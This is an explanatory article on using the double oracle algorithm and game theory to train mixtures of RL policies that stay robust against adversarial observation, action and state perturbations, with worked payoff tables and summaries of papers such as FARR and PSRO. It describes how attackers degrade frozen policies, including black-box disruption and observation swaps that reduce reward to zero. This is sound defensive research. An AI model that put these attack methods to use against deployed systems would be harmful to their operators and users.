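# The double oracle algorithm as a way to train robust AI policies against adversarial inputs

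## Zero-sum games, mixed strategies and exploitability

The double oracle algorithm is a method for solving two-player zero-sum games that are too large to write down in full. It solves a small version of the game, finds each player's best reply to that solution, adds those replies to the small game, and repeats. When researchers use it to make AI systems robust, one player is the system and the other is an attacker who controls part of what the system sees. The algorithm produces a collection of trained versions of the system with a probability for each, and the operator draws one version at random for every run. The method is attractive because game theory guarantees a minimum average score against every attack of an agreed kind, including attacks that nobody has tried. The main question about the method is how much of that guarantee remains when the players are neural networks.

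### A policy and its attacker

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, and today it is usually a neural network. In a simulated walking robot, the policy receives joint angles and speeds from the sensors at every time step and outputs motor commands. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can shift each reading by a small bounded amount before it reaches the policy. The robot's true position stays the same, but the policy acts on false information. The attacker's aim is to lower the reward that the robot collects.

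Engineers normally train a policy once and then freeze it. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker has full access to the frozen policy and can treat it as a fixed part of the environment, which makes finding a damaging attack an ordinary training problem. The attacker in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has no access to the victim's architecture, parameters or gradients, but still learns to disrupt it by interacting with it. Retraining the policy against a successful attack produces another frozen policy, and the attacker can train a new attack against that one.

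Suppose the operator trains several policies with different weaknesses and secretly draws one at random before each run. The attacker may know all the policies and their probabilities, but not which one was drawn, so an attack built for one policy fails whenever another is drawn. The network defender in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) randomises over monitoring configurations in this way, and the intruder knows the probabilities but not which links are being monitored on a given day.

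Drawing a policy at random helps only if the policies fail on different inputs, since a single alteration that beats all of them makes the draw pointless. The draw also has to be independent of the input, because otherwise the attacker could influence which policy is drawn. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states this independence condition explicitly for image classifiers.

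### Payoffs, equilibrium and the minimax theorem

A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. If each player has finitely many options, a payoff matrix M describes the game completely. It has one row for each of the defender's options and one column for each of the attacker's, and each cell contains the defender's average score for that pair of options. The defender tries to maximize this score and the attacker tries to minimize it. If the score is a success rate in percent, the attacker's payoff is 100 minus that rate, so the two payoffs add up to 100 instead of zero. This doesn't change the best strategies, because adding a constant to every cell only shifts the result by that constant, as *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) shows.

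Each row or column is a pure strategy. When the players are AI systems, a pure strategy is a complete policy, covering what the system would do in every situation, rather than a single action. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) sets games up this way. A mixed strategy, or mixture, is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws one. If the defender plays row i with probability x_i and the attacker plays column j with probability y_j, the expected score u(x, y) is the sum of x_i · y_j · M_ij over all cells.

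A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent mixture. At least one best response is always a pure strategy, because a mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores of its pure strategies and can't exceed the highest of them. A pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by switching alone. It is an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching alone.

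John von Neumann proved the central result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. For every finite zero-sum game there is a single number V, the value of the game, such that

V = max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

The left-hand expression is the score when the defender commits to a mixture first and the attacker replies knowing it. The right-hand expression is the score when the attacker commits first. Going first never helps in this kind of game, and it often hurts when players use pure strategies. It is no longer a disadvantage once both players can randomise.

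For a defender, this means that some mixture scores at least V on average whatever the attacker does, and no mixture guarantees more. The defender can publish the probabilities without weakening this guarantee. But the guarantee covers only attacks that are columns of the matrix (the threat set, meaning the attacks the modelled attacker is allowed to make), and because it holds on average, an individual run can still score below V.

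Finding the optimal mixtures is easy when the matrix is small. The defender looks for probabilities x and the largest number v such that x scores at least v against every column. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The attacker's problem is its dual (the matching minimisation problem), and von Stengel derives the minimax theorem from this relationship. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) defines solving a game as computing one optimal mixture for each player. These two mixtures are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

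### A game solved by hand

Suppose a defender has two policies, D1 and D2, and an attacker has two attacks, A1 and A2. The entries are success rates in percent.

| | A1 | A2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| D2 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| D1 with probability 0.4, D2 with 0.6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A defender who has to pick one policy does best with D2, which guarantees a score of at least 40. If the defender instead plays D1 with probability p and D2 otherwise, the expected score is 90p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 50p against A1, and 30p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 50p against A2. Raising p increases the first score and lowers the second, so the worse of the two is highest where they are equal. This happens at p = 0.4, where the expected score is 60 against either attack.

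The same calculation gives the attacker's best mix. If the attacker plays A1 with probability q, D1 scores 30 + 60q on average and D2 scores 80 − 40q. These are equal at q = 0.5, where both are 60. The defender can guarantee an average of 60 and the attacker can prevent anything higher, so 60 is the value of the game.

Neither policy has improved. The guarantee rose from 40 to 60 only because the attacker must choose between A1 and A2 without knowing which policy is running. If the attacker learns which policy was drawn, it answers D1 with A2 and D2 with A1, and the average falls to 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 36, below the 40 that D2 guarantees alone.

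The damage from a leak is limited because the average score under attack can't drop below the worst member's own score under attack. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves this bound for classifiers drawn at random. It also shows that the bound can fail for the more familiar practice of averaging the classifiers' outputs, with an example of two classifiers whose average is easier to attack than either one.

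### How much mixing gains in practice

The numbers above were chosen for convenience, so they don't show whether mixing helps against real attacks on real systems. Most of the direct evidence on that question concerns image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that if the attacker incurs even a small penalty for altering images, no equilibrium exists between a single fixed classifier and a single fixed attack. It also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst case. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a mixture kept 55% accuracy under a strong attack, against 42% for the usual method of training on attacked images. If the attack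 algorithm misses alterations that would have worked, such figures make a mixture look safer than it is.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of why both players randomize. Points at 0 belong to one class, points at −1 and +1 to the other, and the attacker may move any point by at most 1. Each of two simple classifiers errs on a quarter of the points without an attacker and on all of them under attack. Choosing between the classifiers with a fair coin flip lowers the error under attack to three quarters, because the attacker has to push a point at 0 either left or right, and each direction fools only one classifier. If the attacker always pushed right, the defender could switch to the classifier that this push doesn't fool and cut the error to one half. The attacker prevents this by also flipping a coin, and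 the two coin flips together form the equilibrium. The paper also extends the minimax equality to games with infinitely many classifiers and alterations, under mild conditions on how errors are scored.

The gains can also be tiny. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) measured 2 by 2 games in which the defender uses either an ordinary classifier or one hardened against attack. The attacker can't access that classifier, so it designs the altered input on a stand-in, which is also either ordinary or hardened. For one attack method on the ImageNet photographs, the ordinary classifier got 58.16% of images wrong when the stand-in was ordinary and 34.84% when it was hardened. The hardened classifier got 30.01% and 36.41% wrong, respectively. At equilibrium, the defender uses the ordinary classifier 21.53%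 of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%. Always using the hardened classifier gives 36.41%, so hiding the choice from the attacker lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

Across nine attack methods and two image sets, Fenaux and colleagues found that mixing helped in 11 of 18 games, by at most 1.04 points. In the other seven, a pure strategy was already optimal. If a hardened classifier does reasonably well everywhere, mixing in a weaker one adds little. Mixing helps when each policy is strong where another is weak, as D1 and D2 are, and a defender usually has to search for such policies.

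### Floor, ceiling and exploitability

In a large game, V is unknown and the available mixtures are rarely optimal, but any pair of mixtures gives a floor and a ceiling for V. The floor is the score of the defender's mixture against the attacker's best response to it. It can't exceed V, because V is the highest score that any defender mixture can guarantee. The ceiling is the score of the defender's best response against the attacker's mixture. It can't be below V, because V is the lowest score to which any attacker mixture can limit the defender.

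Suppose the defender in the game above plays D1 and D2 equally often, while the attacker plays A1 with probability 0.7. The defender's mixture scores 65 against A1 and 55 against A2, so the floor on the game's value is 55. D1 scores 72 against the attacker's mixture and D2 scores 52, so the ceiling is 72. The value, 60, lies between them.

Exploitability is the ceiling minus the floor, here 17. It is also the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone. The expected score under the current mixtures is 62. The defender could raise it by 10 by switching to D1, and the attacker could lower it by 7 by switching to A2. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

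Papers use "exploitability" for several quantities. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) defines it as the sum of the two players' gains. For two-player games, *ApproxED* (2023) equates this sum with the duality gap, a term from optimisation. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the sum NashConv, and notes that taking the larger of the two gains instead matches the definition of an epsilon-equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a widely used software library for games, defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses this average. The example therefore has an exploitability of 17, 10 or 8.5, depending on the paper.

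*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses a one-sided version, in which each player's strategy has its own exploitability, measured from the value of the game, V. For the defender above, that is 60 − 55 = 5. This is the most useful figure for a defender because it is exactly how much an optimal mixture would add to the guaranteed score, but computing it requires V. Ceiling minus floor can be computed without V, and it can overstate the shortfall but never understate it.

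### Markov decision processes and deep reinforcement learning

Computing either the floor or the ceiling requires best responses, and when the strategies are neural networks, these are trained with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, a reward at every step, and a discount factor that gives earlier rewards more weight. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the process partially observed if the agent sees only partial or noisy observations of the state. A neural policy is a network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each action, and deep reinforcement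 learning adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected reward.

The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). It alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and taking several rounds of small steps that make the better actions more likely. Because steps that are too large can ruin a policy, PPO removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its value when the batch was collected. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

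Lanctot and colleagues point out that if the opponent's mixture stays fixed during training, the learner faces a form of Markov decision process, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the best response. PPO usually finds a good policy this way, but there is no proof that the policy is the best one. If a better attack exists, a floor computed from the one PPO found is too high.

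## Writing an adversarial-input problem as a game

Before training starts, the operator has to decide what the attacker may change, what each side sees and how to score a run. These choices determine the rows, columns and cells of the payoff matrix, and therefore what the floor guarantees. The double oracle algorithm can't correct a bad choice, because it solves whatever game the operator gives it.

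### What the attacker may change

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four exchanges that an attacker could tamper with. A state attack changes the environment, for example by pushing a robot off its path. An observation attack changes the observation the policy receives, an action attack changes the policy's action before it reaches the environment, and a reward attack changes the reward sent back. For each exchange, the attacker can choose only from a set of allowed manipulations.

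In a test of state, observation and action attacks on a 10 by 10 grid, the agent earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 for each step into lava. The attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. Without an attack, the best policy scored 3 in 20 steps. The best state attack cut this to 0, the best observation attack to −100 and the best action attack to −160. A policy that took the two regions into account walked between them and still scored 3, but it is safe only if attacks can't happen elsewhere.

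For observations and actions, researchers usually limit the size of the change at each step. Write s_t for the true observation at step t, a_t for the action that the policy chooses, and p_t for the perturbation, which is the change that the attacker adds. Liang and colleagues use these two threat sets:

- Observation attack: the policy receives s_t + p_t, with ‖p_t‖ ≤ ε at every step.
- Action attack: the environment receives a_t + p_t, with ‖p_t‖ ≤ ε at every step.

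The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation. One common norm is the largest change to any single number, so ε = 0.1 would let the attacker shift every sensor reading by up to 0.1 at once. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general set B(s), which contains every observation the attacker may show the policy when the true state is s.

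*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) describes two other ways to limit action attacks. In the replacement model, the attacker's action ā replaces the policy's action a with probability α, which resembles an occasional sudden push. In the blending model, the environment always receives (1 − α)a + αā, which resembles a constant force, such as extra weight on the robot.

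### What each side sees

Zhang and colleagues use a three-state problem to show the damage that false observations can do. Without an attacker, the best policy takes action 2 in state S1 and action 1 in S2 and S3. An attacker who shows S2 in place of S1, and S1 in place of S2 and S3, makes this policy choose the wrong action in every state and reduces its total reward to zero. A policy that picks actions at random ignores its observations, so the attack doesn't affect it and it still earns some reward.

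Zhang and colleagues used this example to prove that some problems have a random policy that no deterministic policy matches in every state. They also proved that, among policies that react only to the current observation, there may be none that is best from every state. A game needs one number per pair of policies, so the operator has to settle the trade-off between states by fixing how often each starting state occurs.

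The attacker's problem is also easier to solve than the defender's. McMahan and colleagues showed that, in a finite problem, standard methods find the best attack against one fixed policy in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the problem's size. The defender sees only corrupted observations, and finding even a near-optimal defence is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

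Another choice is whether the attacker sees the policy's action before altering it. McMahan and colleagues found that the defender gains nothing by randomising if the attacker sees the action and the policy sees the true state. In the blending model of Tessler and colleagues, the attacker picks its action ā without seeing the policy's action a, and the best policy may have to be random. In their replacement model, there is always an optimal deterministic policy. An operator should therefore settle these details before training a mixture.

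### Limiting how fast the attack can change

The limit ε applies to each step separately, so the attacker may push a reading to one extreme and then to the opposite extreme a moment later. Many real disturbances, such as wind, don't behave like that. Liang and colleagues therefore add a second limit, which they call temporal coupling:

‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄.

They usually set ε̄ to ε/5. With ε = 0.1, a perturbation can change by at most 0.02 per step, so a full reversal from −0.1 to +0.1 takes at least ten steps. Two perturbations of size at most ε cannot differ by more than 2ε, so the second limit has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε.

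Every temporally coupled attack also belongs to the original threat set, so the best coupled attack can't do more damage than the best attack overall. A learned attacker may still do more damage under the tighter limit, because it has a smaller set of attacks to search. With ε̄ = ε/5, an attacker changing a single reading chooses from at most a fifth of the original range at each step. If it changes ten readings, each with its own limit, it chooses from at most about one ten-millionth of the original set. The smaller set also contains many of the effective attacks, since a steady push in one direction can be harder for a walking robot to resist than pushes that alternate.

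Liang and colleagues tested this by training attackers with different values of ε̄ against a policy hardened with WocaR-PPO, an earlier method. The attacker did well at ε̄ = 0.02, but the victim's score rose as the limit loosened. A perfect attacker would never do worse under a looser limit, so the attackers with loose limits must have missed better attacks, which made the policy look more robust than it was. Setting ε̄ close to zero also weakened the attack, because too few perturbations remained. A tester who cares about the wider threat set can train attackers under both limits and keep the lower score.

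*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lets the limit grow during a run. Each step increases ε̄ by a fixed fraction of the previous perturbation's size, which allows the attack to build up. The limit never shrinks, so the coupling can disappear during a long run. For example, if ε̄ starts at ε/5, the fraction is 0.1 and every perturbation has the full size ε, then ε̄ reaches 2ε after 18 steps.

### When the threat set is too wide

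Zhang and colleagues warn that the problem can become trivial if the attacker has no limits, as might happen if a cautious operator allows every conceivable attack. The game solved by hand in the previous section would become trivial if it also had an attack A3 that reduces both D1 and D2 to a success rate of 0, and a policy D3 that abandons the task and gets 5 whatever happens. The attacker could always play A3, so the defender's best choice would be D3.

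| | A1 | A2 | A3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| D2 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| D3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker now always plays A3, the defender always plays D3, and the value of the game falls from 60 to 5. Without D3 the value would be 0 and every mixture of D1 and D2 would be optimal, so the defender couldn't learn how to handle A1 and A2 by solving the game. If A3 can't happen in deployment, the operator has given up a guarantee of 60 for no benefit.

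Removing hopeless attacks by hand is easy in a table but hard in a simulator with many settings. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, automated the step with a method called FARR. The operator chooses a threshold λ, and an attack θ counts as feasible if some policy can score at least λ against it:

max over π of U(π, θ) ≥ λ.

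FARR does not change the payoffs of feasible attacks. For every infeasible attack, it replaces the defender's score with a constant C that is higher than any score the defender could achieve. In the table, λ = 50 makes A3 infeasible because the best score against it is 5. With C = 100, playing A3 would give the defender a score of 100, so the attacker returns to A1 and A2. The defender again plays D1 with probability 0.4 and D2 with probability 0.6, and the value is 60.

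Lanier and colleagues proved that this works in general, as long as at least one attack is feasible. Whatever the defender plays, any feasible attack leaves it with less than C, so an infeasible attack is always worse for the attacker and has zero probability in every equilibrium. An equilibrium of the game with penalties is therefore also an equilibrium of the game without the infeasible attacks, and nobody has to list those attacks in advance.

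### How FARR performed

Lanier and colleagues used policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the form of double oracle that trains best responses with reinforcement learning, to solve the modified game. They added three randomly chosen attacks in each round and trained a separate policy against each to estimate the best achievable score.

The first test, Lava World, is a 5 by 5 grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The attacker hides a goal in any cell except the starting one. The agent loses 1 point per step until it finds the goal, for at most 20 steps. Stepping into lava takes away 15 points and ends the run, even if the goal is there. With λ = −10, goals in lava are infeasible.

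Without FARR, the attacker learned to put every goal in lava. The agent learned to jump in at once, since searching the platform for 20 steps would have lowered its score by 20. Training on all goal positions equally often, a method called domain randomisation, led to the same behaviour because most of the cells are lava. FARR's attacker kept to goals on the platform, and its agent had the best worst-case score on those goals. The mixture was important, because when Lanier and colleagues instead trained one agent and one attacker continuously against each other with FARR's payoffs, the policies cycled and the worst-case score never rose above −9.

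The other tests used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. At every step a random horizontal force between −100 and 100 pushed the robot, and the attacker chose the two parameters of the force's distribution. The thresholds were −1000, 0 and 1000 for HalfCheetah, and 200, 400 and 600 for the other two. To find out which attacks were feasible, Lanier and colleagues trained seven policies on each of 121 parameter settings, for a total of 847 training runs per robot.

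The ordinary attacker consistently chose conditions outside all the feasible sets, and the agents trained against it failed to learn. FARR produced robust policies across the thresholds. Domain randomisation did well only on Hopper at λ = 600. A third method, whose attacker looks for tasks where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, did well there and on HalfCheetah at λ = 1000.

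These attackers controlled only a goal position or two parameters, and random search was enough to find good attacks. Larger threat sets would need a better search. FARR also depends on the policies that estimate the best achievable score. If one of them trains badly, a hard but feasible attack looks infeasible, and the floor no longer covers it. Setting λ above the score an optimal policy could achieve under some deployment conditions has a similar effect, because it excludes those conditions.

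Feasibility is also a weak requirement for observation attacks. In the problem with three states, a defender who knows the attacker's swap can undo it by taking action 2 when it sees S2 and action 1 when it sees S1. The swap therefore counts as feasible, even though the defender can't undo it without knowing about it. FARR removes attacks that defeat every policy, but there may still be no policy or mixture of policies that guarantees a useful minimum payoff against the attacks that remain.

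### Attackers with other aims

All these games are zero-sum, including the one in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), but real attackers often have goals other than minimizing the victim's reward. McMahan and colleagues describe an attacker who earns a reward whenever the victim's action matches a target policy, whether or not this hurts the victim. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that terrorists may also care about the cost of an attack and the propaganda value of the target. For language models, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the attacker and defender separate rewards because their objectives aren't exact opposites.

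A game can also stop being zero-sum by accident. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) considers players who are unsure how the environment behaves. The game stays zero-sum if both players use the payoff computed for the environment that is worst for the defender. But if each player assumes the environment that is worst for itself, their payoffs come from different environments and no longer sum to zero.

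Fortunately, the defender's floor doesn't depend on the attacker's aims. Let T be the threat set, x the defender's mixture and F its floor. Suppose an attacker with any goal at all plays attack t with probability y_t. Each u(x, t) is at least F and the probabilities add up to 1, so the defender's expected score satisfies

sum of y_t · u(x, t) ≥ sum of y_t · F = F.

This argument doesn't depend on the attacker's reward, so the floor also holds against an attacker who wants money or makes mistakes. If x is an equilibrium mixture of the zero-sum game, F equals the value V.

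The proof requires T to contain every attack the real attacker can make, including attacks that react to events during a run. The attacker must also choose without knowing which policy the operator drew, and u must measure what the defender cares about. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), for example, proves that an equilibrium defender answers every prompt safely, but its proof assumes that a bare refusal scores zero.

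Ignoring the attacker's aims makes the defender needlessly cautious. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard can cover one of three targets. Catching the attacker is worth 1 at the first target, 2 at the second and 3 at the third, and missing the attacker is worth 0. Covering the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 gives the defender the highest guaranteed average, 6/11 or about 0.55, wherever the attack comes. But the attacker only wants to avoid capture and values all three targets equally. A defender who knows this can cover the third target slightly less than the others to draw the attacker there.

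| Probability of covering each target | Score if the attacker avoids capture | Score if the attacker minimises the defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.34, 0.34, 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

The second plan scores much better if the defender is right about the attacker and much worse if the defender is wrong. It is also harder to compute in larger problems. McMahan and colleagues note that no general method is known for finding the best defence against an attacker with its own reward, whereas if the attacker is purely hostile, the problem reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) compromises by restraining the attacker during training, so that the environment gradually becomes harder.

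For an operator who mainly wants a guarantee, wrongly assuming that the game is zero-sum is a safer error than leaving a real attack out of the threat set. Being wrong about the attacker's aims lowers average performance somewhat, while omitting a real attack can invalidate the guarantee.

### What a testable claim has to state

An outsider who finds a damaging attack should be able to tell whether it falls within the claim and whether its score refutes the claim. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its threat model in terms of the attacker's objective, knowledge and capabilities. A claimed floor for a mixture of policies needs more detail:

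1. Which exchanges the attacker can alter, at which steps and in which parts of the environment.
2. The norm, the value of ε and its units (raw or normalised readings), and any limit on changes between steps.
3. What the attacker knows in advance, such as network weights and mixture probabilities, and what it sees during a run, such as the true state and the chosen action.
4. What the policy sees and how much of the past it can remember.
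5. The reward, the discount factor, the length of a run and how often each starting state occurs.
6. Any attacks that the operator excluded as infeasible, with λ and the method for estimating the best achievable score.
7. The claimed floor and its statistical error, with the attack algorithm, the amount of training and the number of repeated training runs behind it.

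## The double oracle loop with exact best responses

Once the operator has fixed the policies, the attacks and the payoffs, the game has a definite solution, but the payoff matrix is usually too large to write down. In *CAP-DO*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a game in which a defender picks 3 of 40 sites to inspect and an attacker picks 3 of the 40 to strike. Each player has 9,880 options, so the matrix has almost 98 million cells, and the matrices for games between neural networks have far more cells.

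McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced the double oracle algorithm for games of this kind in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. (Brendan McMahan is not the McMahan mentioned in the previous section for work on attacks.) An optimal mixture often uses only a few strategies, and the best response to one fixed opponent mixture can be easy to find even when the whole game is hard to solve. The algorithm computes best responses repeatedly until it has found those few strategies. In this section, both oracles always return an exact best response.

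### One round of the loop

The algorithm keeps a list R of policies and a list C of attacks. Each list can start with a single arbitrary entry. A round has four steps:

1. Solve the restricted game, in which the defender may use only the policies in R and the attacker only the attacks in C. The solution is a defender mixture x and an attacker mixture y.
2. Search the whole threat set for the attack that does the most damage to x. The score of x against this attack is the floor.
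3. Search all allowed policies for the one that scores highest against y. Its score is the ceiling.
4. If the ceiling minus the floor is no larger than a chosen tolerance τ, stop and return x and y. Otherwise add the new attack to C and the new policy to R, and begin the next round.

Step 1 is a linear program. The defender's side of it is:

maximise v
subject to: sum over i in R of x_i · M_ij ≥ v for every attack j in C,
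sum of x_i = 1, and x_i ≥ 0 for every i in R.

The attacker's side is the dual program:

minimise w
subject to: sum over j in C of y_j · M_ij ≤ w for every policy i in R,
sum of y_j = 1, and y_j ≥ 0 for every j in C.

The best v and the best w are equal, and this number is the value of the restricted game. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the value V of the full game, since both players are missing most of their options. The defender's mixture may do very badly against an attack outside C, as may the attacker's mixture against a policy outside R. Steps 2 and 3 check for these failures. The restricted value lies between the floor and the ceiling, because a player who can choose from the full set does at least as well as one limited to the list.

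McMahan, Gordon and Blum write payoffs as costs to the row player, so the two bounds change places in their paper.

### Solving a 4 by 4 game

The entries below are the defender's success rates in percent. The loop starts with D3 and A3.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 95 |
| D2 | 40 | 80 | 85 | 60 |
| D3 | 55 | 50 | 65 | 75 |
| D4 | 20 | 60 | 45 | 88 |

In round 1 the restricted game has one cell, with a value of 65. The most damaging attack on D3 is A2, which lowers its score to 50. The best policy against A3 is D2, which scores 85. The value of the full game therefore lies between 50 and 85. The algorithm then adds D2 and A2 to the lists.

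In round 2, D2 beats D3 against both listed attacks, so the defender always plays D2. The attacker plays A2, which holds D2 to 80, while A3 would allow 85. The search of the full threat set now finds A1, which cuts D2 to 40. The best policy against A2 is D2, so the ceiling is 80 and only A1 is new.

Round 3 is the first in which the players mix. The defender's linear program is to maximise v subject to

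40x₂ + 55x₃ ≥ v (against A1),
80x₂ + 50x₃ ≥ v (against A2),
85x₂ + 65x₃ ≥ v (against A3),
x₂ + x₃ = 1.

At x₂ = 1/9, the scores against A1 and A2 are both 53.3, and the score against A3 is higher. A4 does no better for the attacker, so the floor is also 53.3. The attacker plays A1 with probability 2/3 and A2 with probability 1/3. Against that mixture, D1 scores 2/3 × 90 + 1/3 × 30 = 70, which is the ceiling, and D1 joins the list.

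In round 4 the lists include D1, D2, A1 and A2, which have the same payoffs as in the game solved by hand earlier. The defender plays D1 with probability 0.4 and D2 with probability 0.6, the attacker plays A1 and A2 equally often, and the restricted value is 60. The defender's mixture scores 79 against A3 and 74 against A4, both above 60, so the attacker can't do better by switching to either. D3 and D4 score 52.5 and 40 against the attacker's mixture, both below 60, so the defender can't improve either. The floor and ceiling are both 60, so the loop stops.

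| Round | Policies | Attacks | Restricted value | Floor | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D3 | A3 | 65 | 50 | 85 | 35 |
| 2 | D2, D3 | A2, A3 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | D2, D3 | A1, A2, A3 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 70 | 16.7 |
| 4 | D1, D2, D3 | A1, A2, A3 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The restricted value is well above the true value in round 2 and below it in round 3. An operator who took the 80 from round 2 as a guarantee would be wrong by 40 points.

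The loop finishes without adding D4 or A4 to the lists, even though D4 is the second-best policy against both A2 and A4. Leaving them out saves almost no work in a game this small, because an oracle that scans rows and columns still reads 15 of the 16 cells. The algorithm saves work when the oracle can find a best response without scanning.

### Why the loop stops at an equilibrium

Suppose both searches return strategies already in the lists. The attacker's mixture y is optimal in the restricted game, so no policy in R scores more than the restricted value v against it. The best response to y is in R, so the ceiling is v. By the same reasoning, the floor is v, so the gap is zero and the loop stops.

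So whenever the gap is above zero, at least one of the two searches has found a strategy that was not in the lists. A finite game has finitely many strategies, so the loop has to stop. Wang and colleagues state that the number of expansions is at most the number of policies outside R at the start plus the number of attacks outside C. For the 4 by 4 game, this limit is 3 + 3 = 6, and the loop needed three. In large games the limit is extremely high, and Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, constructed games in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game's description.

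Both resulting mixtures are also optimal in the full game, because V lies between the floor and the ceiling, and these bounds both equal V when the gap is zero.

The proof of termination requires that the lists only grow, so D3 stays in R even though it has probability zero in round 4. Deleting such strategies would save memory, but the loop could then add and delete the same one forever.

### Stopping early

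In a large game, the gap may not reach zero in the time available. With exact oracles the guarantee still holds, because the floor in any round is the true worst case of that round's mixture over the entire threat set. An operator who stops after round 3 has a mixture that scores at least 53.3 against every attack, and knows that no mixture can guarantee more than 70. The guarantee is therefore at most 16.7 points below the best possible one, and the actual shortfall is 6.7 points.

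Wang and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't depend on how the lists began. In their system, a trained model ranks all the strategies and puts the most promising ones in the lists before the first round. A poor ranking can add rounds, but it can't cause the check to accept a false guarantee. An operator can likewise start from old policies, published attacks or guesses.

If no payoff in the table changes by more than δ, the floor and the ceiling of a given pair of mixtures each move by at most δ, so the gap grows by at most 2δ. For example, if the success rates in deployment differ from those in the table by up to 2 points, the mixture from round 4 still guarantees 58.

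All of this depends on the attacker's search. If the search had missed A1 in round 2 and returned A4, the next most damaging attack, the reported floor for D2 would have been 60 instead of 40.

### A later mixture can be worse

Between rounds 1 and 2 of the example, the gap rises from 35 to 40 and the floor drops from 50 to 40. D2 looked better than D3 because the restricted game contained only A2 and A3, and D2 is strong against both. An operator who had time for only two rounds and deployed the latest mixture would have been better off deploying the initial policy.

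*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an even smaller case, in which both players have the same three strategies. When both players' lists contain only the first strategy, the gap is 2. In the next round, the restricted solution is to always play the second strategy, and the gap rises to 4 because the third strategy, which isn't in the lists yet, heavily exploits the second.

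Keeping records solves most of the problem. The algorithm in McMahan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (2006), stores the highest floor and the lowest ceiling found so far, along with the mixtures that produced them. After round 2 of the example, this version returns D3 (floor 50) and A2 (ceiling 80). The two come from different rounds, which is harmless because the floor depends only on the defender's mixture and the ceiling only on the attacker's. The recorded gap can never rise, and in the example it goes from 35 to 30, 16.7 and then 0.

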